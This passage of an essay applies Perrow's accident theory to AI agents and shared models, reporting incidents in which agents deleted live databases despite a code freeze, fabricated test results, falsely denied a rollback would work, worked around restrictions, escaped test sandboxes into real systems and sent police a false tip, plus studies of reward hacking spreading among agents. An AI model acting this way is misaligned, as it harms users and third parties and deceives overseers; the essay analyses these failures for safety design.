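The checklist for coupling gives a more mixed result. An agent can take successive actions within seconds, faster than a person can read them. But its owner can usually pause it between steps, and half-finished paperwork can wait. The order of the steps is flexible, the goal can often be reached in several ways, and staff can take over. By those tests, an agent is closer on Perrow's chart to a university than to a nuclear reactor.

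Agents often lack a buffer between the systems they can access. Companies keep payroll, the website and customer records behind separate logins partly so that a mistake in one can't reach the others. Giving an agent credentials for all three removes those barriers, even though the systems themselves haven't changed. Permissions therefore affect both of Perrow's axes. Each new permission adds a connection, which makes the system more complex. It may also remove a point where somebody could have stopped a mistake, which tightens the coupling.

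### Deleted databases and files

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes to the live system, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). According to the AI Incident Database, the agent had also produced fake data and made-up test results.

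Lemkin asked the agent about a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent wrongly answered that a rollback wouldn't work. According to an essay by the engineer Jack Vanlightly, Lemkin tried it anyway and got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the feature as covering databases.

The deletion was a case of excessive permission, because the freeze existed only in the instructions and the agent still had access to the live database. Replit responded by automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones. The false answer about the rollback fits Perrow's theory better. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, it misled a person about the state of the system when they had to decide what to do. The saved copy limited the damage only because Lemkin didn't accept the answer. The agent's message that it had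 panicked is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text.

Vanlightly mentions another accident from the same month, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted files belonging to Anurag Gupta, who was experimenting with it. By Gupta's account, the agent tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if the folder existed. When it tried to move files there, Windows gave each one the folder's name instead, so each file overwrote the one before. This was a small system accident, because a failed command and an obscure Windows rule interacted in a way nobody had expected.

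The best-known accident of 2026 happened in April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, is the main source for the sequence of events. An agent built on the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task when it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent used a token that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses, but which also permitted every other operation at Railway. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the backups in the same place. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single command removed both.

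The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Meanwhile, staff rebuilt bookings from payment receipts and email logs. Particle News reports that Railway then recovered the data from disaster backups at another site. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway already delayed some deletions by 48 hours, and it extended the delay to the kind of command the agent had used.

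PocketOS resembles Knight Capital, because small faults at different companies combined. The token's permissions were too broad, the agent misjudged what the volume contained, the deletion took effect immediately, and the backups were deleted along with the database. That last fault is a textbook common-mode failure. But a narrower token or a separate backup under PocketOS's own control would have prevented most of the harm, so the accident doesn't meet Perrow's strict test. Crane, Cursor, the model and Railway each had a chance to add the missing slack. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes how Crane blamed the other three, while many people online blamed Crane.

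There are two accounts of a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Four people told the Financial Times that a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, make changes. According to The Decoder, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the outage affected only a cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company considered the use of AI tools a coincidence. Both accounts are consistent with excessive permissions. The harm seems to have been lost time rather than data, since Amazon reported no effect on its storage or database services.

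The dispute continued in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's internal documents originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. Outsiders would need the technical records to tell whether these outages involved unexpected interactions.

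Two incidents look like the result of giving agents excessive permissions. In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. In October an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

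An accident in September involved a less obvious connection. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folders that point to other folders. A program that empties a junction may empty a folder somewhere else. The deletion took less than two minutes, according to the title of TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. A hidden link like this is a good example of complexity in Perrow's sense, though tighter limits on where the agent could delete files might have contained the damage.

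Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells products that protect against such damage, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The count can't give an accident rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

### Actions on other people's systems

A company can back up its own database, but not the outside systems its software agents can act on. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites. They exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and got around data restrictions and limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

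On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28.

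This was also a case of excessive permission, since the model had live internet access and an incomplete list of prohibitions. Backups could not help, because restoring Anthropic's own files would not retract a message on someone else's system. The spam label, which Anthropic did not control, limited the harm.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This complicates Perrow's view of alternative methods as a sign of loose coupling. An agent that is good at finding other routes to its goal may also find a way around a safeguard, which can make it harder to contain.

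Developers often test agents in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems, but sandboxes have also failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) mentions a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The same partner had built all four tests, so one weakness affected several of them. Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 records but missed a January incident, which the company found in August.

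These failures have some features of a system accident. The false description and the open connection together allowed an exercise to affect real organisations. The description might have done no harm in a sealed environment, and a model told that it was online might have acted differently. But checking the connection before each test would probably have prevented all four incidents, so they don't show that such accidents are inevitable.

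In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. The problem was excessive permission rather than a failed sandbox. By contrast, in a July 2026 incident cited in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and compromised another company's live systems.

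### When agents copy each other

Agents that work in teams often read each other's output, so a mistake can spread even if each agent has narrow permissions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. An honest agent could report the fault or submit code that failed the test. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted such code as cheating.

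In teams that started with an empty record, and so had no example to copy, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. After Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. The sentence looked harmless, but together with a faulty test it led agents to do what the instructions prohibited.

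The cheating then spread through the shared record. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats did not stop the spread. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected. A reviewer can keep bad work out of the final product by rejecting it, but to stop cheating from spreading, it must also hide that work from the other agents.

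Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the other agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Seeing honest teammates fail the test also led some agents to cheat, which may explain part of this gap. The experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are better evidence that agents respond to what they see others do.

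Three rounds after the planted cheat first appeared, 30 percent of agents in the networks were cheating when honest agents stayed silent, and 12 percent when they posted warnings about the faulty test. The timing of a warning mattered greatly. In smaller teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the record already showed it as accepted.

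These results also show signs of slack. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, a new agent that received only its predecessor's notes cheated at nearly the normal rate. Starting again with new agents and a clean record may therefore be an easy way to stop the spread. The spread also depends on which model the agents run on: one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and it is unclear how well the results apply to agents handling email or money.

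Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, consider what such interactions could do outside a laboratory. They define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its parts, which is close to Perrow's idea of complexity. In their electricity scenario, trading agents copy each other and make prices unstable, or keep prices high without agreeing to. In their social welfare scenario, agents end up scoring people although no one set up a scoring system.

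These scenarios are hypothetical, so they can't show how likely the harm is. But they do point to a kind of harm that Perrow's chart handles badly: slow damage to society, which Darius and colleagues distinguish from sudden disasters such as a blackout. Unfair scoring could go on for years without an identifiable accident, and tight coupling would have little to do with it.

### How coupling grows

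An agent can become tightly coupled without anyone planning it. An employee might connect one to the inbox in January, the shared files in March and the bank in June, each time for a good reason. Connecting an agent to two systems creates one pair that can affect each other. Four systems create six pairs, and twelve create 66. A review of the newest connection may cover only the bank and miss the other systems that can now reach it through the agent.

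*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* describes a similar process at Boeing. The software behind the 737 MAX crashes was originally a minor system for rare situations. Boeing gradually gave it more authority and made it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time. The token at PocketOS also had far broader permissions than its purpose required.

This is the best argument for placing agents in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant. The tighter coupling that Bianchi and colleagues forecast in 2023 can come from a series of small permissions, even without a more advanced model. Success encourages people to grant more permissions, because an agent that has handled a hundred small payments correctly seems ready for larger ones. As with clinical advice, requiring a person's approval helps only if that person checks what they are approving.

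### What people can undo

The counterargument is that software allows slack that a reactor doesn't. A company can run an agent in a sandbox, delay its actions for a few hours, or keep old copies of everything it changes. None of these measures requires anyone to understand the model. If Railway's 48-hour delay had applied to the agent's command, the deletion at PocketOS would have been an inconvenience, even though it took only nine seconds.

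An undo feature provides slack only if people notice the mistake while they can still undo it. People usually notice a deleted database within minutes, so a 48-hour delay leaves plenty of time. The same delay would not have helped with the false police tip, which Anthropic found after 72 days. A small wrong change can therefore be more dangerous than a large one. If an agent alters one digit of a supplier's bank details, staff may not notice until several payments have gone to the wrong account and the last correct backup has expired.

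Rollbacks also erase more good work the later they happen. Replit's feature discards every change made after the saved point, including the good ones. That hardly matters after ten minutes, but a rollback after a month could erase thousands of genuine orders. A company can reduce this loss by recording each action separately, so that staff can reverse one without losing the others.

Some effects cannot be undone. Nobody can make a stranger forget a leaked medical record, and a bank may be unable to recover a payment once the recipient has withdrawn the money. A sandbox prevents such effects only while it blocks all outside access, and an agent usually needs some access to do useful work. Designers therefore have to decide what access to allow and put the longest delays on the actions that are hardest to reverse.

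### One agent in three positions

The agent at the refrigerated warehouse could fall in three different places on Perrow's chart, even with the same model and instructions. Many such warehouses use ammonia, a poisonous gas, as the refrigerant.

| What the agent can do | Interactions | Coupling | Worst likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read emails, files and temperature records, and write a daily summary for staff | Moderately complex | Loose | Staff act on a wrong summary |
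| Also change bookings and files, with old versions saved, and schedule payments for the next day | Complex | Loose | Lost money and spoiled orders |
| Also set the compressors and valves of the ammonia plant | Complex | Tight | A release of poisonous gas |

With read-only access, the agent falls somewhere between a post office and a university on Perrow's chart. A misleading email could distort its summary, but staff can check the original. This assumes that the agent can't send anything out. If it can also open web pages, it might leak the company's files even without permission to change them.

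Reversible writes move the agent further towards the complex side of the chart, near universities. A mistake in one booking can affect deliveries, invoices and stock in ways that nobody planned. The coupling is still loose if someone checks the list of payments before the next day, but without that check the delay only postpones the effects of the mistake.

Because the agent controls the ammonia plant, it falls near chemical plants on Perrow's chart. The stored food warms slowly, which gives staff some time, but a wrong valve setting can cause a leak that no backup can reverse. The agent also connects things that the plant's engineers had no reason to consider together, so an email about a late delivery could lead it to change a valve setting. A separate controller without access to email would avoid that connection, even if it used the same kind of model.

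Catastrophic potential depends on what an agent can reach. The accidents described here caused no known deaths, because the agents reached databases, files and websites rather than dangerous equipment. An agent that controlled a warehouse's ammonia system could cause a leak that killed workers and perhaps people living nearby, though at a typical warehouse the toll would probably fall below Perrow's standard of hundreds of deaths at once. An agent with similar control of a large chemical plant might cause an accident that met that standard.

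An agent that can find and exploit weaknesses may reach systems its owner never connected to it, so a list of its permissions can understate its reach. In the tests by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, models affected organisations that nobody had meant to include. The worst case therefore depends partly on how well other people protect their equipment. At the warehouse, a mechanical pressure-relief valve with no network connection would keep working whatever permissions the agent acquired.

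## General-purpose models: one position or many?

A general-purpose model can be part of many systems at the same time. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o commented on diagnoses at Penda's clinics in Nairobi while people elsewhere used it to write software, run agents or chat. These uses belong in different places on Perrow's chart. The model seems to have no position of its own, but the shared supply of the model to all these users may need to be placed on the chart.

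### Why a model alone has no position

When a model gives a wrong answer, nothing happens until a person or a program acts on it, so the model by itself has no coupling in Perrow's sense. If it wrongly reports that a tank is half empty, an engineer can check the gauge, but a program that acts on the answer automatically may start a pump. The same model can therefore need several ratings, as HAL did.

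The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lead people to harmful websites. The email may look ordinary, and the model that writes it never sees the website. A developer could reliably stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, for example in filters that scan incoming mail.

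Agents can also lack information about their surroundings, as when one mistook a live database for a test database. A credential with narrower permissions would have protected the data whichever model the agent used.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents. They also set aside overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they think it makes sense to study the model. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. This seems right. If a developer made a model better at ignoring instructions hidden in invoices, every agent built on it would have fewer small failures. But the agents' connections and permissions, which largely determine their positions on the chart, would stay the same.

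Narayanan and Kapoor developed their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to other general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet. According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club, they also point out that incentives for safety differ by industry. Makers of aircraft and driverless cars have a reason to prevent accidents when it is clear who caused the harm and who must pay for it, while social media companies have had less reason to prevent harm.

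### The shared supply

The comparison with electricity also supports giving the supply of AI its own position on the chart. Perrow put power grids on his chart, and a blackout affects devices as different as a kettle and a hospital ventilator.

A bank, a hospital and a software company that have no dealings with each other may still use the same model. The model is then a common-mode connection between systems that look separate, and none of them would see that connection in a diagram of its own equipment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models.

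*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), describes how American infrastructure increasingly depends on AI from a handful of companies. The AI in turn needs electricity, water and telecommunications, so a failure on either side could make the other worse, which in Perrow's terms is a feedback loop. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to gradually replace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong.

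A fault at one supplier of ordinary software has already disrupted many unrelated organisations at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. The update made the company's software look for data that wasn't there, which crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of those running Windows, but they included many at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. The failure reached each organisation directly from CrowdStrike, rather than spreading from one to another. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days.

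A shared supplier is most dangerous when a system and its backup both depend on it. If a hospital uses the same model to suggest prescriptions and to check them, the check may offer little protection. Sharing a model with an unrelated bank doesn't weaken the hospital's safeguards in this way, though both may lose service at the same time.

### Outages, updates and blind spots

Users who share a model can all have trouble at once because the service stops, an update changes the model's behaviour, or every copy has the same weakness.

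Outages are common. On November 23, 2026, requests to all current Claude models failed more often than usual for 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). The errors affected Anthropic's chatbot, its coding tool and its API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models. Anthropic introduced a fix after 18 minutes, and the service returned to normal an hour later. Users had nothing to repair on their own computers, unlike CrowdStrike's customers.

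Some outages have little to do with the model. In June 2025, a routine operating system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. Although the models had not changed, about 35 percent of ChatGPT requests and 25 percent of API requests failed at the worst point, and the most serious disruption lasted six hours. A year later, OpenAI (2026) reported another incident, which disrupted ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and part of its API for more than two hours.

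An update that changes behaviour is harder to notice, because the service keeps working. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began flattering people and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began restoring the previous version the following Monday. The rollback took about a day. The company later explained that it had combined several changes that each looked useful, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had no specific test for flattery before release, and the people who tried the new version in advance mostly liked it. The changes interacted in an unplanned way, as Perrow described, and the result reached a huge number of people within days, much as a software release reaches a whole fleet of driverless cars.

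Companies that build products on a model have some protection from such updates because they can often choose a dated version that stays the same until the provider retires it. This gives them time to test a new version before switching, though they get improvements later.

A model can have a blind spot from the day it comes out, and the blind spot can cause harm even if no company makes a mistake later. Programmers often use packages, ready-made code that anyone can download. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) found that language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. The researchers took prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times, and 43 percent of the names came back every time. An attacker could publish harmful code under one of these names and wait for people or agents to install it. Many unrelated companies could then make the same mistake,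 and each might think its case was isolated.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Farmers who all plant the same crop can lose everything to one disease. In an algorithmic monoculture, many organisations similarly rely on the same algorithm to make decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can make decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm never breaks down and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

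In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. They choose in random order, and each takes the remaining applicant it ranks highest. Each firm can rank applicants with its own recruiters or with an algorithm available to both. The two firms' recruiters make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

A simple example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose one applicant is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. Recruiters rank the outstanding applicant first 60 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 80 percent of the time. Otherwise, they put the outstanding applicant near the bottom. A firm's chance of hiring this person is then as follows:

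| | Competitor uses recruiters | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses recruiters** | 42% | 36% |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both adopt it. But each then has a 40 percent chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, compared with 42 percent if both had kept their recruiters. When the firms use separate recruiters, the second may recognise someone the first has missed, which can't happen when they share an algorithm.

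Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that this can happen under fairly general conditions, but they did not show that it usually does. In the example, if the algorithm were right 90 percent of the time, both firms would be better off sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much a hiring market with shared advice can lose, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. Hiring also has plenty of slack, so these losses are not accidents in Perrow's sense. The same effect could matter more where organisations rely on each other to catch mistakes.

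### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies would help more if those models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. This avoids treating two good models as similar just because they are both usually right.

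| Set of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

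Random guessing is a low baseline for judging agreement between models, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, but flaws in the test caused some of that agreement.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) later addressed part of this problem by comparing 38 models on ten sets of questions. Its shared-error score allows for each model's error rate and how tempting each wrong answer is. A score of 0 means two models share errors no more than expected by chance, and 1 means the maximum possible agreement. The paper also measured how alike the models' writing was, using the space a file-compression program saved when it stored two models' answers together. The average shared-error score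 was about 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 for the pairs that wrote least alike. Choosing very different models therefore cut the errors shared beyond chance by about half but did not eliminate them.

Question difficulty doesn't fully explain the similarity either. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared where a group of leading models fell short across 62 tasks. The average correlation between models was 0.90, and still 0.84 after adjusting for each question's difficulty.

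Shared errors weaken any safeguard that uses one model to check another, because a model that would make the same mistake accepts the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and the graders gave the less accurate models higher marks than they deserved.

Asking many models and taking the most common answer has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. A law firm that treated agreement among the models as confirmation would sometimes be most confident in a wrong answer.

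### Can users switch to another model?

The best objection to giving the shared supply of models its own position on the chart is that users who can easily switch models have a substitute in Perrow's sense, which makes the coupling looser.

Some users can switch models within seconds. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes companies that spread their work across models from dozens of providers, with software choosing a model for each request. If one provider's service stops, the software can send requests to another, but only if the company has set up the accounts and tested the alternatives beforehand. A clinic that switched to an untested model during an outage would not know how often the new model was wrong, and might do better to let its staff work without AI for an hour.

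Substitutes can also fail at the same time. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. *Anthropic’s Claude is experiencing a widespread outage, causing elevated errors* (McNeal, 2026) reports that a year later, a Microsoft outage broke the link between Claude and Microsoft 365 before Claude had a separate outage. Another model that needed the same Microsoft files would probably have had the same trouble. Even without a shared fault, a competitor may not have enough spare computers to serve all of a large provider's customers if they arrive at once.

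After a bad update, the best substitute is usually the model's previous version. But someone first has to notice that the behaviour has changed, which may take much longer than noticing an outage.

Switching models helps least with blind spots, because the user has no obvious reason to switch and the next model may be wrong too. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A calculation based on how often each pair of models failed together had predicted only 2.3 percent. The sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be from 3 to 8 percent. Even so, the result shows that comparing models in pairs can give too much confidence in a large group of them.

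Even when one of the models is right, it can be hard to tell which one. On a mixed set of questions, the best of 15 models was right 92.3 percent of the time. Always choosing a model with the correct answer would have raised this to 96.7 percent, but the automatic methods Chen tried achieved almost none of that improvement. A second model is therefore a good substitute during most outages but only a partial check on the first model's answers. A laboratory test, a fixed limit or a mechanical valve is a better check because it is less likely to share the model's mistakes.

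The shared supply of general-purpose models is complex but, for now, fairly loosely coupled. A model connects systems in ways their owners may not see, but if it fails, most users can wait an hour, use another provider or do the work themselves. The coupling will tighten if organisations give up the staff and older equipment that make this possible. Shared models can also be dangerous without a complete breakdown. In trading, for example, funds with similar models can all need to sell at once.

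Narayanan and Kapoor's later work is compatible with this view, although it mostly concerns misuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that trying to keep advanced AI from spreading is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. An organisation following this advice would avoid relying on one model for both its ordinary work and its safeguards.

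The European Union's AI Act regulates both uses and models, though most of its rules depend on the use. It bans some uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants or helps keep the electricity supply safe. The same model can therefore be part of a high-risk hiring system and a lightly regulated writing tool. Companies that provide general-purpose models have separate duties, whatever their customers do with the models. They must document their models and give information to businesses that build on them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. The Act defines this risk partly by the model's reach and by whether harm can spread through the products built on it. When regulators decide which models qualify, they consider, among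 other things, whether a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which is a rough measure of how many organisations share a common-mode connection.
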